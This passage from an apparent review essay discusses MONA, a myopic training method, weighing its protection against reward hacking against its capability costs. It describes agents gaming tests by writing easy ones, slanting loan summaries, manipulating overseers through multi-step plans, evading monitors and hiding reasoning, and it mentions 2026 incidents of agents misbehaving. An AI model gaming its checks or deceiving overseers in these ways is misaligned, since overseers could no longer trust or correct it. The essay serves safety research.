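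This third premise is the weakest. An overseer can approve of a bolt because it matches a drawing or passes a strength test, without predicting the whole construction. An overseer can also know that a novel will contain propaganda without composing a version that would persuade them. Ngo considered this second case and replied that the overseer would still have to analyse the propaganda to know whether it would help sales. That is true if the overseer cares only about sales, but one who objects to propaganda could withhold approval regardless of its effect on sales.

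When Filan raised this argument, Lindner accepted that such a policy could be optimal even under myopic training, but he thought agents were much less likely to learn it. The novel-writing agent already has a long plan to manipulate the overseer, while MONA is meant to affect whether an agent develops such a plan during training. Lindner expects that the first steps towards one would usually earn less approval than ordinary behaviour.

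#### Converting approval into reward

Ngo also argued that approval and reward are interchangeable in theory. If *M* is the total score that myopic training gives an action, one can define a reward

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

where *s′* is the next state and *a′* is any action available there. The second term cancels the best score the agent could get next. An agent that maximises the sum of these rewards over the whole episode will therefore choose the same actions as a myopic agent that maximises *M*. On this view, it is unclear what myopic training adds.

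The test-writing example shows where the equivalence breaks down. Thorough tests score 0.095 and easy tests score 0.090, and the best possible program scores 1 on either. With γ = 1, the converted reward is −0.905 for thorough tests and −0.910 for easy ones. The returns then depend on how well the agent programs:

| Tests the agent writes | Return if it writes the best program | Return if it passes 60% of thorough tests |
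|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.095 | −0.305 |
| Easy | 0.090 | 0.090 |

For a perfect programmer, thorough tests lead by 0.005, just as they do under MONA. But for the weak programmer, easy tests lead by 0.395, the same as under ordinary RL before the conversion. Ngo's formula guarantees that the two kinds of training have the same best policy, but it doesn't guarantee that they push an imperfect agent in the same direction.

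### Small errors in reward and in approval

Rohin Shah, who was later senior author on the MONA paper, agreed with Ngo that myopic training need not produce an agent that thinks only about the short term. He instead defended the training by arguing that a small error in specifying a reward can give an agent an incentive to do something catastrophic, while a small error in approval is unlikely to.

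His example was an agent in a boat-racing game that went round in circles because this earned more points than racing. A person judging each action would not have approved of the circling.

Ngo doubted that errors in approval would stay small. Suppose an agent collects berries and the overseer approves of whatever they expect to increase the harvest. If gaining power would increase it, the overseer's approval will encourage the agent to gain power, just as a reward for berries would. Shah replied that an overseer who saw the agent trying to take over the world for the sake of berries would disapprove. Ngo answered that an overseer who noticed this could also penalise it through the reward.

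That answer leaves out steps whose purpose the overseer does not notice. Ordinary RL credits these steps by default, while MONA credits them only if the overseer has a positive reason to approve. The two methods respond similarly to behaviour the overseer understands, and Shah's argument is most convincing for behaviour the overseer does not understand at all.

Shah thought he and Ngo mainly disagreed about whether people can approve of an action without estimating its consequences, and Ngo broadly agreed. Shah expected the overseer to be more capable than the agent, perhaps because other AI systems would help it judge. He conceded that an overseer training a *more* capable agent would probably have to focus on consequences. This concession matters for MONA because Farquhar and colleagues developed it for agents whose plans people may be unable to follow.

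The alignment researcher Abram Demski partly agreed with both Ngo and Shah. He agreed with Ngo that you can't use surface features, such as whether training adds up several rewards, to tell whether it is myopic. A myopic learner that copies a far-sighted one will behave much like the original. But he thought Shah had identified what the concept should capture, which is training where small errors in the feedback are unlikely to cause large errors in the outcome.

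Demski thought this depended on how errors spread. He considered an overseer made up of many assistants who answer one another's questions. Independent mistakes in their answers would do little harm, but one wrong conclusion about human values could affect all the answers that relied on it. He did not know how to turn this distinction into a definition of myopic training.

His distinction applies to multi-step hacks. Suppose a hack needs five preparatory steps and the overseer has a 10% chance of wrongly favouring each one. If the mistakes are independent, the overseer favours all five in only one in 100,000 cases. If they all come from one false belief about what success looks like, the overseer may favour all five in one in ten cases. Approval based on outcomes makes such correlated mistakes more likely, because a single fault in the measured outcome raises the score of every step that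 leads to that outcome.

Shah initially suggested that the overseer could watch the whole episode and then approve or disapprove of each action. Ngo objected that this would restore the original problem. If the agent's first ten actions mislead the overseer into admiring the resulting state, the overseer will look back and approve of all ten. The overseer would then be assigning by hand the credit that ordinary RL assigns automatically. The MONA paper rules out approval based on what actually happened, which is the position Ngo's objection supports.

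### Foreseeing the result but not the route

Filan argued that a forecast can mislead an overseer only if the overseer correctly predicts a high reward but misses what is wrong with how the agent will get it. For instance, an overseer could see that a new company structure will bring large profits but not that the profits will come from something they would reject. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward has no reason to approve of the action, and one who foresees both the reward and the agent's bad way of getting it would disapprove.

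Learning more about the future can therefore make an overseer's judgement temporarily worse. An overseer who knows nothing about the company's prospects gives the scheme no special approval. One who has read only a profit forecast approves of it, and one who also knows where the profits come from would reject it.

Lindner accepted this description but thought the two safe cases were more likely than the middle one. He found it hard to think of realistic stories in which someone predicts the future very well but does not notice the bad route. Filan had claimed only that the middle case was possible, and Lindner agreed that a prediction market could produce it.

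Filan's other example was an agent that delegates its work to an opaque optimizer, meaning anything that pursues a goal by methods the overseer cannot predict. It might be a computer program, a corporation or another person. Suppose the agent starts a program whose written goal is to raise a shop's sales. The overseer reads the goal, correctly expects sales to rise and approves, but cannot tell whether the program will improve the products or deceive the customers.

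Lindner replied that the overseer in this example approves of anything that pursues the stated goal, and so applies the faulty outcome reward before the work has begun. He said that designers have to avoid this when they choose an approval signal, but that his team had no general method for doing so. Filan considered forbidding overseers to approve of new optimizers, but it would be difficult to define a new optimizer, since even asking a friend for help could qualify.

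The example is more realistic than the propaganda novel, because agents already delegate work to other agents. It also suggests a practical limit on delegation. An overseer could judge each task the second system carries out, or approve the delegation only if that system's methods were as restricted as the agent's own. Either rule would make the route visible to the overseer again, but would also remove some of the benefit of delegating.

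#### Whether training would find the middle case

Lindner replied to Ngo that training seldom moves an agent towards such hacks, so Filan constructed a story in which it would. An AI makes chemicals for a person to evaluate, and by accident one of them is slightly toxic and makes people feel pleasantly woozy. The person imagines trying it, realises they would give it a good rating, and so approves of it now. Slightly more toxic chemicals then earn slightly more approval, so training can gradually increase the toxicity.

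Lindner did not object to the logic of this story and said the question was how often such cases occur. He later pointed out that foresight has an advantage even here, because a person who sees a forecast in which they take a chemical and then start approving of things is likely to become suspicious, while someone who gives feedback only at the end has already taken it. Forecasting separates the person's judgement from the effects of the action, but this helps only if they ask *why* their future self would approve.

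### The case for judging with hindsight

Outcomes can lead to hacks, but they can also expose an overseer's mistakes. Ngo gave the example of an agent that sends an email. A myopic overseer has to judge the email at once, while under ordinary RL the judgment can wait for the reply, which may make it much clearer whether the email was any good. Later events can also reveal manipulation. If an agent changes its plan sharply when the overseer starts paying attention, that is evidence that the original plan was manipulative, and a later penalty could discourage such plans.

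In 2025, Liang and co-workers proposed a method called RLHS to counter sycophancy. Overseers see a simulated outcome of the AI's action before they judge it. Farquhar and colleagues discuss this proposal and argue that foresight, combined with other methods for catching single-step hacks such as sycophancy, will be safer for future systems with superhuman abilities.

A made-up example shows what hindsight can correct. A customer asks a chatbot whether a laptop has a feature that it lacks. The customer rates a false "yes" at 0.9 and an honest "no" at 0.6, because the false answer is more welcome. After a simulation in which they buy the laptop and look for the feature, they rate the false answer at 0.1 and the honest one at 0.7. The loan task gives the opposite result:

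| Behaviour | Feedback before the outcome | Feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot invents a laptop feature | Favours the false answer by 0.3 | Favours the honest answer by 0.6 |
| Agent slants a loan summary | Favours neither summary | Favours the slanted summary by 0.3 |

The customer in the first case wants the feature and can check whether it is there. In the second case, using nationality raises the score, even though the designers wanted to exclude it. Hindsight helps when the outcome reveals something the overseer cares about but could not see at first, but it does harm when the outcome measures the wrong thing and the agent can raise that measure without anyone noticing.

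The agent's influence over the measurement also matters. If a chatbot falsely claims that a laptop has a feature, a faithful simulation will expose the lie. But the chatbot could persuade the customer that the feature is hidden and will appear after an update. If the simulation ended before the update was due, the customer might still give a high rating. Rating in hindsight therefore requires a simulation that runs long enough to reveal the error and a judge whose standards the agent has not changed.

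Much of the apparent conflict disappears when the agent takes only one action. The agent then has no later step to prepare for, so showing the overseer the action's consequences cannot create a hack that requires two of the agent's own steps. MONA already uses outcomes in this limited way when it rewards a program for passing its tests. The main danger comes from using the test result to judge the tests themselves, because the tests helped determine that result.

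Developers could therefore judge some steps of a long task by their outcomes and others in advance. An agent repairing a website might receive feedback on whether a page loads, because the result is immediate and hard to fake. An overseer would judge the agent's changes to the monitoring software before they are made, because those changes affect whether later results can be trusted. This approach requires developers to know which actions can influence a measurement, and the agent may find some they missed.

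### Selecting among finished agents

Outcomes can also influence an agent even when the training itself ignores them. Developers usually train several versions of a model and keep the one with the best results. If they use a faulty outcome measure, they will tend to keep versions that exploit it. Choosing between versions this way has a similar effect to updating the weights to credit preparatory steps with later reward. For example, a search program chose the compiler that looked up stored outputs because of its test score, without any training of the model.

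For an illustration with MONA, suppose a developer trains ten agents on the programming task. They write easy tests in 5% of attempts on average, and this share varies between agents with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The agents are otherwise alike and pass 60% of thorough tests. An agent that writes easy tests with frequency *p* gets an average program score of

$$0.60\,(1-p) + 1.00\,p = 0.60 + 0.40\,p$$

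The agent with the highest score is the one that writes easy tests most often. Among ten agents, the top scorer will write them nearly 10% of the time, about 1.5 standard deviations above average. If the developer trains ten more agents from this one, keeps the top scorer again and repeats the process, the rate could reach about 50% after ten rounds, assuming the variation stays the same and MONA's own training does not lower the rate.

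Real selection would probably be less efficient, because agents also differ in ability and a better programmer scores higher without any hack. If the share of thorough tests that agents pass has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, most of the difference in scores comes from ability, and choosing the best of ten would raise the share of easy tests by only about 1 percentage point. Selection also uses much less information than training, since each round is a single choice among ten agents, while ordinary RL adjusts the weights after every batch of attempts.

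The effect could still matter if developers select many times or if some runs contain a large exploit. Developers can also select for outcomes when they design the approval process. For example, they might try twenty sets of instructions for the grader and keep the set whose agents earn the highest outcome reward. Although the grader never sees an outcome, it may end up with instructions that happen to make it approve easy tests.

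Developers can reduce this pressure by choosing between agents on a measure that the agents cannot influence, such as the reference tests in the programming task. The measure also has to be better than the training reward. If developers selected loan agents by their accuracy on new applications whose labels had the same bias, they would still favour the agents that used nationality.

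## What myopic training costs in capability

Switching from ordinary RL to MONA can have three drawbacks. The agent will usually earn less observed reward, by design. It may also miss good strategies that no overseer would approve in advance. And a person or a model has to judge the agent's steps, which takes time and money.

### Lower observed reward

An agent trained with MONA earns less observed reward almost by definition, because MONA does not optimise for total reward. The developer loses nothing of value if the extra reward would have come from an exploit, as in the test-writing task, where the MONA agent's programs did better on the reference tests.

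An agent trained myopically may earn less reward because it hacks less or because it is less capable. To tell which, a developer needs a good measure of performance that was not used in training. Farquhar and colleagues describe the choice to use myopic training as accepting a possible fall in measured performance to improve properties that may be impossible to observe.

The expectation of lower reward from myopic training also assumes that ordinary RL finds high-reward strategies, which it may not do, especially when successes are rare. Lindner told Filan that MONA could plausibly improve performance in the near term.

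### Two theorems about the best case

Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about how well MONA can perform. Both assume perfect optimisation and measure performance by the environment's reward, even where that reward is faulty.

In one result, the overseer's approval equals the value *V\** that an optimal policy would get from the next state, *s′*. MONA then chooses

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \big( r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V^*(s')] \big)$$

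This is the Bellman optimality condition, and a policy that satisfies it in every state is optimal. *V\** already accounts for the best possible future, so the overseer has in effect done the rest of the planning, and the agent only has to compare its immediate options.

The other result replaces the optimal policy with an expert's. Approval is now *V*ᴱ, the average return the expert would get from the next state. The expert's own action has a score of *V*ᴱ(*s*), and MONA picks the action with the highest score, so its choice scores at least that much. Applying this at each step in turn, with γ = 1, gives

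$$V^E(s_1) \le \mathbb{E}[r_1 + V^E(s_2)] \le \mathbb{E}[r_1 + r_2 + V^E(s_3)] \le \dots \le V^{\text{MONA}}(s_1)$$

In the second expression, MONA chooses one action and the expert finishes the task. In the third, MONA chooses two, and in the last it chooses every action. The expected return never falls from one expression to the next, so MONA does at least as well as perfect imitation, which would only match the expert.

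The following made-up example shows both the improvement and its limit:

| First action | Immediate reward | Expert's return afterwards | Score under MONA | Total if the MONA agent continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Shortcut | −1 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Unfamiliar | −2 | 3 | 1 | 18 |

The expert takes the usual action and earns 5. The MONA agent takes the shortcut, then finds another improvement and earns 8. It never takes the unfamiliar action, because the expert would not know how to follow it up. The agent would have known how and could have earned 18. Earning 18 requires departing from the expert's habits twice, and the first departure looks bad to an overseer who does not foresee the second.

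Neither theorem shows how much capability a developer would lose by using MONA in practice. An overseer who knew *V\** would already know the value of every possible position, which in chess would be the result of perfect play from that position.

The expert's value function is the average return the expert would actually get. The expert may not know this value, so the expert's opinion can differ from it. A developer could measure it by having the expert finish the task many times, but approval would then depend on outcomes.

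MONA's guarantee assumes exact approval, and it weakens with the length of the task if approval is only an estimate. If each estimate is wrong by at most ε, MONA may choose an action up to 2ε worse than the expert's, and over *T* steps these losses can add up to 2ε*T*. For example, if the overseer estimates the chance of success to within 2 percentage points, the possible loss reaches 100 points after 25 steps, which makes the guarantee worthless. This is the worst case, and real errors would often cancel out.

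### Human judgement as a ceiling

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on Go, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote a standard textbook on reinforcement learning, argue that the lost strategies matter a great deal. Their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, excerpted in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), criticises rewards based on "human prejudgement", in which an expert decides whether an action is good. They say such rewards usually put an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because an agent cannot discover a better strategy if the expert undervalues it. They think agents need grounded rewards, which come from the environment itself, to go far beyond existing human knowledge.

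MONA's approval is prejudgement in this sense. Silver and Sutton also want agents to learn from long streams of experience instead of short interactions, while MONA reduces the optimization horizon to a single step. A better overseer would raise the ceiling on performance but not remove it. The capability loss would also grow as agents improved, because the overseer would fail to recognize the value of more of the strategies they could find.

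Filan gave the example of an agent that proposes an unusual business plan, which a simulator predicts will do very well. If the overseer remains sceptical because the plan looks strange, the agent learns to propose more conventional plans and the business does worse.

Lindner's main reply is that judging an idea is easier than coming up with it. When he advises students, he often reads research proposals that he thinks someone should definitely pursue but that he would not have come up with himself. An agent trained on his approval could therefore become much better at research than he is, and training on the approval of a team of stronger researchers could improve it further. An agent could also explain a new idea to the overseer before being judged on it, or carry out familiar ideas much faster than any person.

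This reply implies a higher limit on capability, but a limit remains, because Silver and Sutton's objection covers both strategies that people fail to invent and those they fail to appreciate. Lindner accepts that outcome-based RL might produce a more capable system if the reward were well specified or the developers were lucky. He claims only that MONA could produce agents well beyond human level, good enough for work such as automating AI alignment research.

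The ceiling also matters less where nobody can measure outcomes in time to train on them. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay from the research organisation Ought, gives long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research as examples. Developers cannot wait thirty years to score a forecast, but an overseer can judge its reasoning now. Judging the process therefore lets developers train systems that they could not train on outcomes.

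Silver and Sutton also propose a way to handle faulty rewards, in which a high-level objective represents people's goals and a lower-level reward function selects and combines signals from the environment to serve it. A small amount of human guidance could then direct a large amount of experience. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a 2026 blog post, objects that their essay does not explain how this would work, including which signal should take priority when two conflict. The scheme could correct a signal that leads to visibly bad results. But if people are pleased with the result of a hack they have not noticed, their guidance will favour the hack.

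Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue this approach. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the company is scaling up reinforcement learning with no human data so that agents develop non-human strategies for reasoning. Sequoia is an investor, and its description covers the company's goals rather than its results.

### Learning by trial and error

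Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, was more critical in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, which assesses a proposal that the writer Holden Karnofsky had explained to him. Shah later confirmed that the proposal was the same idea as MONA. In one example, people ask an AI to make cheaper lidar, a laser sensor for cars. The AI thinks inside a closed system and then proposes a step, such as sending an email. People judge some of the proposals before anyone carries them out, and training uses each judgement to adjust only the thinking that led to that proposal.

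Byrnes accepts that myopic training would avoid rewarding harmful actions that nobody had noticed. But he expects a very large "alignment tax", meaning the capability developers give up for safety. He thinks the tax could even be infinite, leaving the AI unable to do anything significant.

His estimate assumes that advanced AI will learn from experience roughly as a human brain does over a lifetime, and he warns that his view might not apply to language models. A person who starts a business learns largely by trying things and seeing how customers respond. If an AI depended on learning this way, cutting the link between its actions and their results would remove most of what it had to learn from.

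A language model starts with a great deal of knowledge from text. It can also read the reply to an email and change its plan during the same task, even if the reply never affects the reward for sending the email. Myopic training should therefore reduce capability less in an agent built on such a model. The loss could still be large in work that depends on skills that people have not written down and overseers cannot recognise.

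### Move 37 as a test case

In Go, the reward for winning is correct, so MONA has no reward hack to prevent, and any playing strength the agent loses brings no benefit in return. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made AlphaGo's move 37 difficult or impossible to learn, because the move relied on foresight that surprised people.

Experts partly understood AlphaGo's strange move once they saw it, but MONA requires an overseer who scores such a move *higher* than the ordinary alternatives. According to Filan, the commentators were not convinced it was the best move. Modern Go programs rate it as correct, but they do not rate all of AlphaGo's strange moves that way, so some scepticism would have been justified.

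Filan proposed measuring the loss by training a Go program with MONA, using the value function of a 5-dan amateur as approval, and seeing how far the program surpassed the amateur. A 5-dan amateur is good but much weaker than a professional. Filan expects such a player's value function to give move 37 a low score, while that of a top player in 2016 might have given it a high one. Lindner suggested that a team of experts could debate each move, but Filan thought it would be easier to use an existing program of amateur strength, perhaps with some ability to look ahead.

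The second theorem guarantees that perfect optimisation would produce a program at least as strong as the amateur, provided the value function was exact. The experiment would measure how much stronger the program is, and could also test longer horizons. With a ten-move horizon, a program might learn openings whose benefit appears only about ten moves later, even if the amateur disapproved of the first move.

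Lindner liked the idea of training a Go program with MONA and noted that open-source versions of AlphaGo exist. Nobody appears to have published a result by October 2026. Even a very strong program would show only that MONA can be used with little loss of capability in a game with clear positions and a correct reward. The experiment could not measure how well MONA protects against reward hacking.

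### Why companies do not already train this way

In an online discussion of the MONA paper, a reader asked why companies were not already using the method if it could produce capable agents. The objection is serious because companies are competing to build computer-using agents, and judging each step would let them train on tasks whose outcomes are slow or expensive to check. If the method worked well, we would expect one of them to have adopted it.

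Shah, who works at Google DeepMind, declined to speculate about companies' reasons, but he did not think any company was so efficient that nobody could suggest an improvement. He also said MONA would often lower observed reward and there was little serious reward hacking at the time, so a company probably would not want to use it yet.

Companies have not adopted MONA, which is some evidence that it does not improve capability. In coding and mathematics, they can test models on problems not used in training, and they would notice if MONA produced better results. But a company that compares methods by a score with a loophole will prefer the method that exploits the loophole. The lack of adoption is therefore stronger evidence about tasks with reliable measures than about the tasks for which Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA.

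The same reader also worried that the agent would learn to please its judges without getting anything done. Shah gave the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. A careless overseer might approve when it clicks on "Menu". But the overseer sees what has happened so far, so they should next approve returning to the previous page, and then clicking "Book". He expected the agent to waste a few clicks sometimes but still be able to do the task. He took no position on how it would compare with an agent trained on outcomes.

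### The expense of judging every step

MONA saves a little compute because training does not have to pass later rewards back to earlier steps. Lindner told Filan that producing the approval takes a lot of resources, probably more than this saves.

People could not judge every step of a large training run. One run by Wong and colleagues contained 102,400 attempts. If each attempt had a hundred steps and each step took a minute to judge, the judging would take one person about 171,000 hours, or roughly 95 years of full-time work.

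Models can judge much faster, but the compute they need depends heavily on the size of a step. The reader who questioned Shah imagined an agent that takes a trillion small actions of about ten tokens each. Three models then write 10,000 tokens debating each action, or about 1,000 tokens for every token the agent writes. Shah recommended steps about a hundred times larger, which would lower that ratio to about ten to one if the debate stayed the same length. He also thought that a single person or model could judge a weak agent without a debate.

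Developers can also judge only a sample of the steps, as in the procedure Byrnes describes. Judging one step in a hundred would reduce even the 1,000-to-1 ratio to 10 to 1. But the skipped steps would provide no training signal, so the agent would need more attempts to learn the same amount.

MONA may recover some of the lost capability because agents find good first steps sooner. Suppose a task requires five correct actions in a row and the agent has a one-in-four chance of guessing each. With only an outcome reward, it succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts and learns nothing from the rest. With approval at each step, it gets a useful signal on the first action about once in four attempts, and later attempts can build on that. Lindner saw this kind of effect in some of the team's experiments.

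*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* limits this argument by proving that, under standard assumptions about data coverage, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from judgements of each step. Roughly, the data must already include enough behaviour similar to what the agent needs to learn. Approval can help an agent start producing such behaviour, so its advantage should be greatest when early successes are rare. It may be small for an agent that already succeeds in a third of its attempts.

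### Evidence on process rewards and learned approval

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that process supervision performed better than outcome supervision and also benefited alignment. In that experiment, Lightman and co-workers used the reward models to choose among finished solutions from a fixed model. They did not train that model with RL, so the result does not show whether an agent loses capability when its training excludes later rewards.

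In *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, Li, Hu and Wang (2025) trained agents with a method called RLTR, which rewards an agent for making all the searches and calculations that a question requires, whether or not the final answer is right. A language model judges whether the sequence of tool calls is complete, and the agent loses points for repeated or faulty ones. They compared this with ordinary training in which the same judge model scored the final answer.

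RLTR improved the completeness of the agents' planning by about 8 to 12 percentage points. The judge that measured this was larger than the one used in training but applied the same standard, so some improvement is unsurprising. The results on 855 questions with known answers are more convincing:

| Model | Trained on final answers | Trained with RLTR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.0% correct | 45.6% correct | 5.6 points |
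| Qwen3-8B | 45.2% correct | 51.6% correct | 6.4 points |

One reason for the gain is that the outcome measure was poor. Li and colleagues checked 925 attempts by hand and found that the completeness score was right 74.6% of the time and the answer score 65.3%. One agent, asked to find the temperature difference between Beijing and Shanghai, looked up Beijing and invented the figures for Shanghai. The answer judge accepted the result, but the completeness judge detected the missing search.

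The RLTR result supports the idea that judging the process can produce a better agent when nobody can judge the outcome reliably. It is weak evidence about MONA, because RLTR gives one reward to the entire sequence of calls, and the judge sees what the tools returned. RLTR changes what the reward measures but still credits early actions with the final result. Shah also treats the source of the feedback and whether rewards are passed back to earlier actions as largely separate choices.

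RLTR also trained planning separately and left the final answer to an untrained model. This separation improved accuracy by 2.3 points on the smaller model and 3.0 points on the larger one before RL began, so the new reward cannot account for the whole difference.

The only experiment on MONA's capability with a learned overseer is a small pilot by Nathan Heath, an independent researcher, in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026). Heath used the grid world with the camera and replaced the accurate approval with two simple classifiers. One estimated the chance that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the chance that it belonged to the hack. The reward was the difference between the two estimates.

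In the best run, the agent never hacked but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% in the original data with accurate approval. The two agents had such different amounts of training that it is hard to tell how much of this gap is a loss of capability. The best run lasted 1,536 steps and the longest lasted 3,072, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An episode can take 50 moves, so 1,536 steps may be only about 31 full episodes.

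Undertraining could explain the entire gap. It could also explain the absence of hacking, since an agent that can barely move one box into the hole is unlikely to block the camera and deliver two. Heath acknowledges both possibilities. The pilot has not been peer-reviewed, and most settings had a single run. A fair test would train agents with accurate approval and agents with learned approval for the same million steps, several times each. Until someone does this, we can infer almost nothing from the 11.9% figure about the capability a MONA agent would eventually reach.

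### When the trade is worthwhile

Farquhar and colleagues say that the choice depends on how much good or harm unfamiliar strategies could do, and on how likely an agent is to learn each kind. A simple calculation makes this concrete. Let *p*ᴳ be the chance that ordinary RL finds a good strategy that no overseer would approve, and *G* its value. Let *p*ᴴ be the chance that it learns a harmful hack that MONA would have prevented, *L* the loss this would cause, and *d* the chance that the developer catches the hack in time. If judging the steps adds a cost *C*, MONA is worthwhile when

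$$p^H (1-d)\, L > p^G G + C$$

Suppose the agent's ordinary work is worth 100. It has a 20% chance of finding a strategy worth another 30, and judging costs 4, so MONA costs 6 + 4 = 10. If the chance of a harmful hack is 10%, the loss that would justify MONA depends on how well the developer can catch hacks:

| Chance of catching the hack in time | Loss above which MONA is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
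| 50% | 200 |
| 90% | 1,000 |
| 99% | 10,000 |

A developer whose monitor catches 99% of hacks has little reason to use MONA unless the possible loss is at least a hundred times the value of the agent's work. If the agent learned to evade the monitor and the catch rate fell to 50%, that threshold would drop to twice the value of the work.

MONA can also be worthwhile when there is no risk of disaster. In the test-writing task, ordinary RL reliably learned the hack and produced a program that did not work. Here *p*ᴴ is near 1 and *d* is near zero, and the value lost from the agent's ordinary work when it hacks is enough to justify using MONA. In Go, *p*ᴴ is zero, so MONA is never worthwhile.

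Developers can also limit optimisation in other ways. Filan described conservative methods, in which an agent avoids actions that might earn a low reward or hands control to a person when it expects one. Quantilization instead aims for a good result, such as the 90th percentile of possible rewards, because the very highest rewards may come from hacks. Filan thought MONA would probably be more capable than most conservative methods and less capable than quantilization, though a developer using quantilization would have to guess where hacking begins. Lindner saw no clear winner in theory, because developers can adjust both MONA and quantilization to be safer or more capable, and he wanted to see them compared in experiments.

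### The advice on current systems

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to train their current agents with MONA. They thought these agents were too weak, and the stakes of their uses too low, to justify the possible loss of capability. They also expected developers to detect and patch reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm, and recommended that they improve monitoring first.

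They named two situations that would change this advice. If models appeared able to copy themselves and spread, developers should assume that they would fail to detect or patch some important hacks. Developers might also need MONA earlier if even rare hidden failures of a safety property were unacceptable and they could not trust the monitor to find them all.

Part of this reasoning no longer holds. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were neither weak nor confined to low-stakes work. OpenAI also took more than two months to discover the earlier misbehaviour in training, which is slower than the advice assumed. Shah's remark that there was little serious reward hacking is also out of date.

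The case for trying better monitoring first is stronger. The defences in *SWE-Marathon* caught every known bypass, and a strong enough monitor worked in Wong and colleagues' medical-advice task, although training against weaker monitors can teach a model to evade them. Farquhar and colleagues concluded from their loan task that developers should not combine a monitor's penalty with full-horizon RL unless they can tolerate agents that hide their reasoning. This applies even to developers who never use MONA.

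The 2026 incidents raise the estimates of *p*ᴴ and *L* in the calculation above, but how much capability myopic training loses is as uncertain as before. The incidents also do not show that MONA would have helped, because nobody has traced them to delayed reward.

As of October 2026, no developer appears to have reported training an agent with MONA, though one could be using it privately, since developers publish few details of their training. RLHF on single replies is the nearest common practice, and Lindner considers it almost MONA already, but it does not test what happens when an agent has to take a hundred steps with only an overseer's forecast to guide it.
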